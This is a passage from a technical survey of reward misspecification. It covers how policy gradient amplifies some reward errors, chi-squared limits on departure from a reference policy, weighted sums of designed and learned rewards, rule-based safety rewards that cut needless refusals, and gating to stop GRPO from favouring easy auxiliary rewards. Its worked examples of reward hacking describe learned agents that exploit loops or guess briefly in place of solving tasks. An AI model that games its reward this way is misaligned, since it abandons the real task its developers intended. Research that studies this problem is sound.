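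These networks were tiny by current standards. The accepted policy in one traffic task had a single layer of four units. The experiments show that greater ability can turn a harmless flaw into a harmful one, sometimes abruptly, but they do not show how often this happens in much larger systems.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

How much an error matters also depends on how the agent learns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual method of training language models by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, and each update makes those with above-average reward more likely. Internally the model gives each output $y$ a score $z(y)$, and a higher score means a higher probability. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, the score changes at the rate

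$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $\hat r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the current average reward.

Both factors can make an error harmless. If an output's reward is below the initial average, training pushes its score down, and it makes little difference whether the reward is slightly too low or far too low. The exception is the best output, which the model needs to learn. If an output is very improbable, $\pi(y)$ is close to zero, so the output has almost no influence on training.

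That second protection weakens as training continues. Shang and colleagues prove that errors confined to improbable outputs barely change the result over a fixed period of training, but for their bound to hold over a longer period, those outputs must start with exponentially lower probability. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) calculates the effect of stronger optimisation exactly for a case with five possible outputs. One faulty reward overrates two poor outputs that start with probabilities of 3.5 and 0.5 per cent. As optimisation becomes stronger, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. A second faulty reward overrates a worthless output that starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and the average true reward falls from the outset. The errors are similar in size, but only the first reward looks good in an early test.

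The formula also explains why an accurate reward can be slow to learn from. Suppose that someone closes the courier's checkpoint loop, and that the untrained robot takes the pavement on 1 per cent of trips, the lawn on 49 per cent and the pond on 50 per cent. The average true reward is then 0.1 + 1.96 − 5 = −2.94. Training on the true reward changes the scores at these initial rates:

- pavement: 0.01 × (10 + 2.94) = 0.13
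- lawn: 0.49 × (4 + 2.94) = 3.40

The lawn's score rises about 26 times as fast as the pavement's, although the pavement is the better route. Once the robot nearly always crosses the lawn, the average is close to 4 and the pavement's score rises at only 6 times the small probability of taking the pavement, so learning almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

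A reward that wrongly gives the lawn −10 avoids the delay. The average becomes −9.8, so the lawn's score falls and only the pavement's score rises. An error that underrates a mediocre output can therefore help by steering training towards the best one. Shang and colleagues confirmed this in small simulations where the best output was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. Changing the 0.8 to −1 led the policy straight to the best output, and the advantage grew as the best output became rarer.

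The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even when they do not change which output is best. A bad output with a middling reward can delay learning if it is common at the start of training. The more familiar harm comes from rewarding a bad output more than the best one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues equate Shang and colleagues' harmful errors with rewards that are too high, and note that such rewards account for most known examples of reward hacking. But the insulin reward is too low for good treatment, so it falls under the exception for cases where the best outputs are underrated.

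Shang and colleagues tested a practical version on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. Each prompt carried two formatting requirements. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one under partial credit, but it learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two requirements were about equally likely to be met at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some cases partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting probabilities are only part of the explanation.

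The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to risk. Developers usually rate a learned reward by how often it ranks pairs of answers correctly, which counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 different reward models and compared each reward model's accuracy with the improvement it produced. They also tested a measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below the model's current average. This measure usually predicted improvement better than accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The study used another reward model in place of the true objective, so these figures don't rest on human judgement. The theory covers only a single prompt, a simplified model and exact updates, and it doesn't address tasks where one action changes the situations that follow.

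### Limiting departure from a reference policy

A designer who cannot find the dangerous errors can try to keep the agent where the reward is known to be accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy takes this approach. It relies on their definition of a reasonable stand-in, which requires the designed and true rewards to have a positive correlation, $\rho$, under some existing policy, called the reference policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when an agent trained on the designed reward earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This is more lenient than requiring the agent to match the best attainable policy, since a mediocre result does not count as hacking if it beats the reference policy.

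Their theorem gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward. Write $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{\hat r}$ for the standard deviations of the true and designed rewards under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_r} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{\hat r}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\hat r}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the ratio of how often the new policy reaches each situation and action to how often the reference policy does, minus 1, averaged over the new policy's behaviour. It is infinite if the new policy does anything the reference policy never does. Maximizing the right-hand side is equivalent to maximizing the designed return minus a penalty of $\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a weaker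 correlation requires a larger penalty.

Suppose the courier robot's choice of route is a single action, and that in 100 trips the reference policy takes the pavement, the lawn and the pond 33 times each and the loop once. The correlation is 0.91 and the multiplier on $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 3.3. A robot that always loops does so 100 times as often as the reference, so $\chi^2$ is 99 and the penalty is about 33, far more than the 12 points the loop earns. The policy that scores best after the penalty takes the pavement on 41 per cent of trips, the lawn on 56 per cent and the loop on 3 per cent. Its true return averages 6.4, compared with 1.3 for the reference and 0 for the loop. The improvement over the reference is 5.1, more than the 3.8 the theorem guaranteed. Nearly all of this gain comes from avoiding the pond, and the robot still crosses the lawn more often than it takes the pavement.

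Language-model developers already use a similar limit, but they normally measure distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' choices of words. Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes. The first is to compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its choices in each. If a policy gives a patient slightly less insulin than the reference does at every step, its actions stay close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The second is to use the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy favours behaviour that is rare under the reference. If a policy always does something that the reference does on one trip in 100, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If the reference does it on one trip in 10,000, the divergences are 9.2 and 9,999.

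Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the divergence from its output, because the frequency of every situation can't be calculated directly. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. In the language-model task, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. Limits on actions and on situations are equivalent in this task because each prompt gets a single answer.

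| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Lockdown | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Designed reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared limit on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
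| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Every limit prevented the collapse that followed unrestricted training, though performance still declined slightly in the insulin task with the KL limit. The chi-squared limit achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over the reference in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 per cent in the lockdown task. In the tomato task it beat training on the true reward, which suggests that the last row is not a strict ceiling. In the language-model task it was only slightly better than the KL limit. The results for each method use the best of several penalty weights. A designer who can't observe the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way, and the theorem's formula requires a correlation that can't be measured without the true reward.

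A policy's KL divergence from the reference is an imperfect measure of its danger. In another calculation by Wahi, one policy has a divergence of 0.013 and another 0.280, but the nearer one is worse. It raises the probability of an overrated output from 33 to 40 per cent, while the farther one lowers it to 15 per cent. A limit on KL divergence still caps the damage. If the error in the reward varies over a range of width $M$, a policy at divergence $d$ can widen the average gap between the designed and true rewards by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. In the courier example, the error runs from −4 on the pavement to 12 on the loop, so $M$ is 16, and a divergence of 0.02 allows the gap to grow by at most 1.6 points.

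An agent that has to stay close to a bad reference policy cannot become very good. If the reference never takes the pavement, the chi-squared limit rules out the best route, along with everything else the reference never does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that language-model developers usually start from a model that already performs well, and they designed their own method for tasks that lack such a policy.

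In the courier example, improving the reference policy can remove the guarantee even though nobody has changed the reward. Suppose the policy improves until it takes only the pavement and the lawn. The designed reward ranks those two routes in the wrong order, so its correlation with the true reward falls from 0.91 to −1. The reward learned from people's comparisons of the same two routes has a correlation of 1. An agent that maximised it without leaving those routes would take the pavement and never try the pond, which the learned reward overrates.

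## Adding the two rewards with fixed weights

The simplest way to combine the two rewards is a weighted sum. The designed reward can keep a weight of 1, which leaves the designer a single number, $w$, to choose:

$$R = r_{\text{designed}} + w\,r_{\text{learned}}$$

Researchers still use this formula. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's reward at each step is the environment's reward plus a weighted prediction of how a person would rate the action. The prediction is included because people may prefer a safer action to the one that performs best. A trip's return is the sum of its rewards, so the same weight also combines the two returns for a whole trip.

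### The range of weights that works

The table gives the combined return of the courier's four routes for any weight, and then for three particular weights.

| Route | True objective | Combined return | w = 1 | w = 4 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pavement | 10 | 6 + 3w | 9 | **18** | 36 |
| B, lawn | 4 | 8 − 3w | 5 | −4 | −22 |
| C, checkpoint loop | 0 | 12 | **12** | 12 | 12 |
| D, pond | −10 | −10 + 5w | −5 | 10 | **40** |

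The robot circles the checkpoint at any weight below 2 and drives into the pond at any weight above 8. Between 2 and 8 it takes the pavement, which it would not do under either reward alone.

Each limit is the gap in designed reward divided by the gap in learned reward. The pavement scores 6 points lower than the loop on the designed reward and 3 points higher on the learned reward, so its total is higher once the learned reward's weight exceeds 6/3 = 2. It scores 16 points higher than the pond on the designed reward and 2 points lower on the learned reward, so the pond's total is higher once that weight exceeds 16/2 = 8.

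The designer can't calculate these limits without knowing that the loop and the pond are the routes that cause problems. Someone who had seen only the pavement and the lawn would find that any weight above 1/3 ranks those two correctly, and could choose a weight of 1, which would produce a robot that never delivers anything.

There may also be no good weight. If the fitted function had given the pond 12 points instead of 5, the best route would switch directly from the loop to the pond at a weight of about 1.8. The pavement would not be the best route at any weight, even though its scores under both rewards would be unchanged.

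### When the sum is worse than both rewards

In the courier example, a badly chosen weight gives results no worse than using one of the rewards alone. In other cases, adding two usable rewards produces a bad one. Suppose a company trains a model to answer customers' complaints. The designed reward is a program that checks for required phrases and references to company policy, and the learned reward mostly measures how friendly a reply sounds.

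| Reply | Designed | Learned | Equal sum | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, correct but stiff | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Y, correct and warm, without the required phrases | 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Z, fairly warm, with most of the phrases and no solution | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 |

Training on the designed reward alone would produce X, and training on the learned reward alone would produce Y. Both solve the customer's problem, but adding the two rewards with equal weights would produce Z, which does not. Z scores highest for every weight between 3/7 and 7/3. Outside that range the sum selects X or Y, so no weight improves on using a single reward.

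In the courier example, only the designed reward overrates the loop and only the learned reward overrates the pond, so each can counteract the other's error. Here, both rewards overrate Z, so adding them adds their errors. Two rewards that are each right most of the time can therefore produce a poor combined reward if they are wrong about the same behaviour. Such shared errors are more likely when both rewards respond to the same superficial features or come from the same data.

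### Units and normalisation

The effect of a weight depends on the units of both rewards. The courier's designer set a checkpoint at 4 points, but the scale of the learned reward depends on how consistently people preferred one route to another, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns more lopsided choices into larger differences in reward. If a new round of labelling doubled every learned value, the learned reward would still rank the routes in the same order, but the good weights would now run from 1 to 4. A weight of 5, which used to select the pavement, would send the robot into the pond.

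Adding a constant to the learned return of every trip still has no effect on the best route, but adding a constant at each step can change which weights work. Comparisons of equal-length clips cannot rule out such a per-step constant. Suppose the learned reward contains a spurious 0.25 points per minute. The six-minute pavement route gains 1.5 points and the twelve-minute loop gains 3, which halves the pavement's lead and raises the lower limit on the weight from 2 to 4. With 0.5 points per minute, the lead disappears and no weight can make the pavement route score higher than the loop.

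A common remedy for mismatched units is to divide each reward by its standard deviation, so that both vary by about the same amount. The result depends on the behaviour used to measure the variation. If the courier takes all four routes equally often, the standard deviations are 8.4 for the designed reward and 3.0 for the learned one. Dividing by them is equivalent to using a weight of 2.8, at which the pavement scores highest. Once the courier has learned to avoid the pond, the standard deviations over the other three routes are 2.49 and 2.45, so the effective weight falls to 1.02 and the loop scores highest. A designer who recalculates the normalisation during training therefore changes the objective, even if the weight in the code stays the same.

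### Counting the same feature twice

The two rewards may also score the same thing. Suppose a courier robot can pass a playground or take a detour that lasts three minutes longer. People count each minute as a loss of 1 point and disturbing the children as a loss of 5, so the detour is better by 2 points. The designed reward subtracts 1 point per minute and has no term for the playground. The learned reward matches people's values on both. When the two are added with equal weights, the extra three minutes subtract 6 points and disturbing the children subtracts 5, so the robot passes the playground. It would take the detour if it used the learned reward alone, or if the learned reward had more than 1.5 times the weight of the designed one.

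Shi and Knox have a procedure for removing redundant terms from a hand-chosen list. The designer draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, marks the outcomes the reward must account for and assigns a cost to each possible measurement. An outcome is covered if the reward measures it directly or if all its immediate causes are covered. For example, if lateness is the only thing that makes a delivered meal cold, a reward that measures lateness needs no separate term for temperature. Shi and Knox prove that finding the set of measurements with the lowest total cost is equivalent to finding the lowest-cost way to cut a network, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

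The procedure requires someone to know the causes and works on terms a designer can list, but a neural network trained on comparisons has no such list. A designer could still check for overlap by comparing the learned reward for pairs of trips that differ only in duration.

### Rule-based rewards for chatbot safety

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI added written rules to a learned reward to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The learned reward came from annotators who ranked answers only by helpfulness, on prompts that contained no unsafe requests, so its training data gave it little basis for scoring refusals. When Mu and colleagues used it to score answers to requests that the model should refuse, the scores did not separate perfect refusals from rude ones or from answers containing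 the forbidden material.

The designed part began as a policy that said which requests to answer, which to refuse briefly and which, such as requests about self-harm, to decline with sympathy. Researchers broke the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or judges the user. A separate language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. These probabilities, together with the probabilities of five overall grades from ideal to disallowed, gave between 18 and 23 features $\phi_i$ for each type of response. The combined reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ was

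$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the learned helpfulness reward. Its weight stays at 1, and a computer fits the weights of the rules around it.

Mu and colleagues call the fitting an inner loop. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers of deliberately different quality, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed ones and a dangerous answer. The policy determined how they should rank. For every pair in which answer $a$ should beat answer $b$, the fitting procedure tried to reduce

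$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\big)$$

This penalty disappears once $a$ leads by at least 1 point. If the helpfulness reward scores a dangerous answer 2 points above the refusal, the rules have to score the refusal 3 points above the dangerous answer to avoid the penalty. Fitting therefore adjusts the weights for the learned reward's scale and mistakes. It takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are so few weights.

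The same calculation would find a good weight for the courier. If the pavement must score at least 1 point more than every other route, any weight from 2.33 to 7.5 works. But someone first has to specify that the pavement should score higher than the loop and the pond. Mu and colleagues could do this because they knew what kinds of bad answer to expect and could have a model write examples.

In the outer loop, researchers test the combined reward on rankings they held back from the fitting, and change the features or the formula if it performs badly. They do this before starting the compute-intensive reinforcement learning. With the largest language model as grader, a worse answer outscored the ideal one in 0.3 per cent of comparisons for brief refusals and 1.5 per cent for requests the model should answer. With the smallest grader, those rates were 5.2 and 32.7 per cent.

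Mu and colleagues compared the result with a model trained on the helpfulness reward alone and with one whose reward model had also learned from human safety comparisons. The table shows the percentage of answers free of disallowed content and the percentage of permitted requests that the model did not refuse. The last column is the F1 score, an average that is high only if both percentages are high.

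| Training reward | Evaluation | No disallowed content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Human | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | Human | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus rules | Human | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| Helpfulness only | Automated | 87.0 | 97.8 | 92.1 |
| With human safety comparisons | Automated | 99.0 | 84.4 | 91.1 |
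| Helpfulness plus rules | Automated | 94.0 | 95.0 | 94.4 |

The model trained on human safety comparisons was the safest, and the one trained with rules was somewhat less safe but made far fewer needless refusals. On 790 unsafe prompts taken from public conversations, the automated measure found no disallowed content in 99.8 per cent of answers from the model trained on human comparisons, 96.0 per cent from the one trained with rules and 69.3 per cent from the one trained for helpfulness alone. F1 weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, so a developer who worried more about unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the human comparisons.

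In the human evaluation, researchers on the team rated answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. The automated evaluation used the same statements as the training reward, which could favour the models trained with rules. Those models had also been trained on ideal answers before reinforcement learning. In a smaller model, this earlier training without the rule reward improved safety moderately, but less than the full method did.

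The combined reward did seem to work better than either reward alone. When Mu and colleagues removed the helpfulness reward from the safety prompts and trained on the rules alone, the smaller model refused slightly more permitted requests. The rules also corrected a learned reward with the opposite fault, as adding them to the overcautious reward model cut needless refusals by about 16 percentage points.

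An imbalance in the comparisons had caused that caution. The first model trained on them refused every permitted request in the evaluation, because only a third of the comparisons for such requests included a refusal marked as bad. The safety data made up 1 per cent of the reward model's training data. Researchers added more bad refusals by hand and retrained the model, and the table shows the corrected version. With a rule, they could have penalised refusals of permitted requests directly.

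Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, giving the five grades evenly spaced values from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for disallowed content. With these values, only 2.9 per cent of brief refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying every value by 10 raised this to 67.5 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for the fitted weights. The hand-set weights generally caused more needless refusals than the fitted ones, although they could make the model safer.

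### Rules extracted from preferences

Writing rules takes expertise, so Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, had a language model write them. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in text before answering, 256 pairs of answers from a preference dataset called UltraFeedback and asked it to justify the preferred answer in each pair. The model then extracted rules from its reasoning and merged the duplicates. During training, a smaller language model marks each answer 1 or 0 on every rule. The average mark is the rule score, and the reward is written as a plain sum:

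$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{rules}} + r_{\text{learned}} - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

The last term penalises departure from the starting model.

The sum as written puts no weight on the rule score, but in practice Wang and Xiong multiplied that score by 10 and subtracted 7.5 to bring it to a similar size to the learned reward. Subtracting 7.5 has no effect on training, because the algorithm compares each answer with others to the same prompt and the constant cancels. Multiplying by 10 has a large effect, because an answer that satisfies every rule now gets 10 points more than one that satisfies none, instead of 1 point more.

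On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, the method won 21.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 after an adjustment for answer length. Training on the learned reward alone won 15.1 per cent, and the best of the versions tuned to control length won 16.8 per cent. The gain was much smaller on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, where the method won 77.2 per cent of comparisons with the starting model and the learned reward alone won 75.9 per cent. When Wang and Xiong trained for two passes through the data, performance on UltraFeedback declined under the learned reward alone but stayed high with the rules added. This test used only 128 examples.

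The marker gave a 1 only if the answer satisfied the rule and was concise, so a long-winded answer could lose the mark for every rule. Counting brevity under every rule may have helped, since learned rewards often favour long answers, but it means the improvement did not come only from the extracted rules. When Wang and Xiong removed the scaling, the brevity requirement or both, the adjusted win rate fell to between 14.5 and 16.5 per cent, no better than the best baseline.

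The rules and the learned reward also came from the same preferences. Language models generated those preferences, and language models judged the results. If the preferences contain a mistake, both parts of the sum may repeat it, as they do for reply Z. This experiment could not reveal such a shared error because it had no independent measure of what people want.

### Human approval added to a task reward

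Researchers compared ways of adding human feedback to a task reward well before they applied such feedback to chatbots. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) trained a model to predict a person's approval of each action, using the approval and disapproval the person signaled while watching an agent. They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The task reward subtracts 1 point per time step. They tried eight ways of using the predicted approval.

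| What the predicted approval changes | Methods |
|---|---|
| The reward | Add a weighted approval term; add approval as potential-based guidance |
| The estimated return of each action | Start the estimates from approval; add a multiple of approval to the estimate whenever the agent uses it |
| The agent's inputs or options | Supply approval as an extra input; offer the most approved action as an extra choice |
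| The choice of action | Add weighted approval when choosing; sometimes take the most approved action outright |

Several of the methods produced a better final policy, or earned more reward during training, than either the approval model or reinforcement learning alone. This evidence comes from one simple task and feedback from two people, but adding rewards is only one of the options listed.

Adding the two rewards with fixed weights can work poorly when people judge actions by their long-term effects. Knox and Stone point out that a trainer usually considers those effects. If someone approves of a step because it will lead to the goal, the approval already includes the value of reaching the goal, and adding up approval at every step counts that value repeatedly. Using approval to estimate an action's return avoids the repeated counting.

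Knox and Stone also assumed that the task reward was right. They called it "flawless" because it defines the task, and they required the influence of human approval to fade so that the best policies would stay the same. In their weighted-sum method, the weight on human approval falls by 2 per cent after each episode. Fading suits a task reward that is reliable but slow to learn from. If the courier started with a weight of 4 and reduced it at this rate, the weight would drop below 2 after 35 trips, and the checkpoint loop would become the best route again.

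In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) treat people's judgments as a further objective rather than as temporary help. They first train a policy on the designer's baseline reward, then ask people to compare pairs of trajectories. Starting from the baseline narrows the range of policies, so people only have to judge where their input matters most. The resulting policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. They collected comparisons in a user study and used them to train a policy for a robot moving among people in a simulated environment.

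The pavement, the loop and the pond are all Pareto optimal routes for the courier. The lawn is not, because the loop scores higher on both rewards. A person shown the three optimal routes could immediately choose the pavement without knowing anything about weights. But this requires someone to look at the routes, and a search that starts from the best policy under the designed reward would start with the loop.

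Trying many weights will not produce every Pareto-optimal policy. A reply Z that scored 4 on both rewards would be a compromise between X and Y, but it would need a weight above 1.5 to beat X and below 0.67 to beat Y. No weight meets both conditions, so Z would never be chosen, even if people preferred it.

### Choosing weights by asking people

In Shi and Knox's comparisons of invented trips, the reward is a weighted sum of measurable terms, such as duration and cost, and only the ratios between the weights matter. Suppose that a person prefers a trip with measurements $x^+$ to one with measurements $x^-$. The weights $w$ must then satisfy

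$$w \cdot (x^+ - x^-) \ge 0$$

which rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary through the space of possible weights. The algorithm invents the next pair of trips so that its boundary passes near the middle of the remaining region, and either answer removes a large part of it. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms, and only logarithmically with the precision required. With two terms there is one unknown ratio, and if each answer halves the remaining range, ten answers reduce it to about a thousandth.

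Two well-chosen questions would be enough to find the courier's window. A preference for the pavement over the loop implies a weight above 2, and a preference for the pavement over the pond implies a weight below 8. People can answer these questions because they can picture the trips. They could not say whether 3 more points from a neural network are worth 6 fewer from a formula, so questions about invented scores work only for reward terms that people understand.

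Shi and Knox present it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict, since each question divides only the weights still possible. For the same reason, the method can't detect that no weighted sum fits. In the complaints example, people prefer X to Z, which implies a weight below 3/7. The algorithm would then never ask about Y and Z, because that question only separates weights above 7/3 from those below. But people prefer Y to Z, which requires a weight above 7/3, so asking would have shown that no weight was right. A single mistaken answer can also permanently exclude the correct weights. Shi and Knox support the method with proofs about its efficiency and report no experiments.

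### Choosing weights by their results

A computer can also judge the weights by the policy they produce. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, start with a primary reward that measures success but gives little guidance, and an auxiliary reward that contains a designer's advice. Their method, BARFI, trains on

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\,r_{\text{primary}}(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\,r_{\text{aux}}(s,a)$$

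where $s$ is the situation and $a$ the action. The two weights can vary with the situation, and $\phi_1$ is an additional learned reward. An inner process trains a policy on this mixture. An outer process measures the policy's return under the primary reward alone, and changes the mixture to raise it. If the advice leads to bad policies, the outer process can reduce its weight to zero.

Ignoring the advice would also be a solution, but a useless one if the primary reward is too sparse to learn from. The outer process therefore selects for mixtures that produce good policies even when the agent heavily discounts later rewards. Such mixtures have to reward good actions promptly. BARFI estimates how a small change in the mixture would alter the finished policy, which avoids retraining from scratch for every mixture.

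Gupta and colleagues tested good and bad advice on Mountain Car and on CartPole, where an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. Higher scores are better.

| Task and advice | Plain sum | BARFI |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, advice from a good policy | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, advice from a bad policy | 9.0 | 475.5 |
| Mountain Car, advice from a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mountain Car, reward for high speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

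The plain sum did slightly better on CartPole when the advice was good, but its performance collapsed when the advice was bad. BARFI did well in all four cases. In a grid world with 100 points for reaching the goal and 50 for entering the central square, it learned to penalise the central square, because the 50 points would otherwise have encouraged the agent to keep returning there. In a harder task, a simulated running animal received a reward for moving forward and a penalty for the effort its joints used. When Gupta and colleagues multiplied the penalty by four, the ordinary methods made no progress, but BARFI still learned to run.

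The outer process needs a primary reward that people can trust. If the courier's designer made the designed reward primary, the loop would earn the highest score, so giving the learned reward enough weight to change the route would not improve that score. If the learned reward were primary, BARFI would favour the pond. To find the pavement, BARFI would need some other measure, such as an inspector's report that the parcel arrived and the grass is intact. The inspector would have to assess enough finished trips to show which changes to the mixture helped, but would not have to guide the robot at each step.

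## When the easier reward crowds out the main task

A weighted sum can also fail when both rewards measure something people want. Suppose a language model earns 1 point for a correct answer to a maths problem and 1 point for an answer of fewer than 200 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Solving the problem takes several steps and may fail, but the model can always write something short. If it guesses in a few words, it always earns the point for brevity and is occasionally correct as well. Training on the sum can teach the model to stop solving problems, even though neither reward contains a mistake. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, work out when this happens.

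### A model with two rewards

Their model has one prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward stands for the main task, such as correctness, and the auxiliary reward for a desirable extra, such as brevity. The policy can aim for the primary reward, aim for the auxiliary reward, or take a null action that earns nothing. The table gives the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Aiming for the primary reward | Aiming for the auxiliary reward | Null action |
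|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | 0 |
| Primary only | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary only | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Neither | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ | 0 | 1 |

The compatibility, $\eta$, is the chance that one answer earns both rewards. The success rate, $\rho$, is the chance that an attempt at the main task succeeds when it does not earn both.

Write $f(r_P, r_A)$ for the combined reward. Li and colleagues call $f$ symmetric if it pays the same for the primary reward alone as for the auxiliary reward alone, as an equal sum does. Both actions earn both rewards with probability $\eta$, so that part cancels when we compare them. In the remaining cases, the auxiliary action always earns one reward and the primary action earns one only with probability $\rho$. On average, the auxiliary action therefore earns more by

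$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and each reward worth 1 point, the auxiliary action averages 1.1 points and the primary action 1.01. But the primary action gives a correct answer 91 per cent of the time and the auxiliary action only 10 per cent.

The theorem concerns GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of the auxiliary action tends to 1 under any symmetric $f$ that gives a higher value for one reward than for none, and at least as high a value for both as for one. This holds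 from every starting policy, even one that strongly favours the main task. The proof follows the average update at each step and ignores random variation in which answers the model samples.

The theorem describes the end of training, which may take many updates to reach. In one calculation, the policy starts by taking the primary action 45 per cent of the time and the auxiliary action 5 per cent. Training at first makes the primary action more common, and the auxiliary action takes 10,235 updates to reach 99 per cent of answers. With a higher compatibility, a lower success rate and a different start, it takes about a million updates to reach 99 per cent.

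The result counts as reward hacking only if people prefer the primary action. If a correct answer is truly worth $w_P$ and a short one $w_A$, people prefer the primary action when $\rho w_P > w_A$. The equal sum suits someone who values a short answer as much as a correct one. For everyone else, both rewards are sound but weighting them equally is wrong, and the obvious remedy is to give the auxiliary reward a smaller weight.

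### Why a small weight may not be enough

In this model, training with ordinary policy gradient selects the primary action if the auxiliary weight is lowered to less than $\rho$ times the primary weight. Because the same weights apply to every prompt, a policy with a success rate of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.3 on another needs a ratio of auxiliary to primary weight below 0.3.

GRPO makes hard prompts more of a problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that eight answers to a hard problem are all wrong and two of them are short. If the auxiliary weight is $w$, the short answers earn $w$ and the others earn 0. The average is $0.25w$ and the standard deviation $0.433w$, so each short answer has an advantage of

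$$\frac{w - 0.25w}{0.433w} = 1.73$$

The weight cancels, so cutting it from 0.1 to 0.001 would not weaken the push towards short wrong answers in this group. Such groups are common on hard problems. If each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, 43 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer.

Li and colleagues calculated the effect for rewards that no single answer can earn together. When the policy initially chose the auxiliary action 60 per cent of the time and the primary action 10 per cent, and the success rate was 0.45 or lower, the policy came to favour the auxiliary action at every auxiliary weight they tried, down to a thousandth of the primary weight. At a success rate of 0.9, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight was safe.

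Leaving out the division would stop the weight from cancelling. But in their training experiments, Li and colleagues tested that version of the algorithm only with equal weights, and it collapsed too. This leaves open how well it would do with a small auxiliary weight.

### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

The remedy Li and colleagues propose is a gate. They call one reward the anchor and pay the other only when the model has earned the anchor. With correctness as the anchor, the combined reward is

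$$R = r_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda r_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. A short wrong answer earns the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. Li and colleagues prove that training then converges to the primary action for any positive $\lambda$, provided the main task sometimes succeeds and the two rewards are not perfectly compatible.

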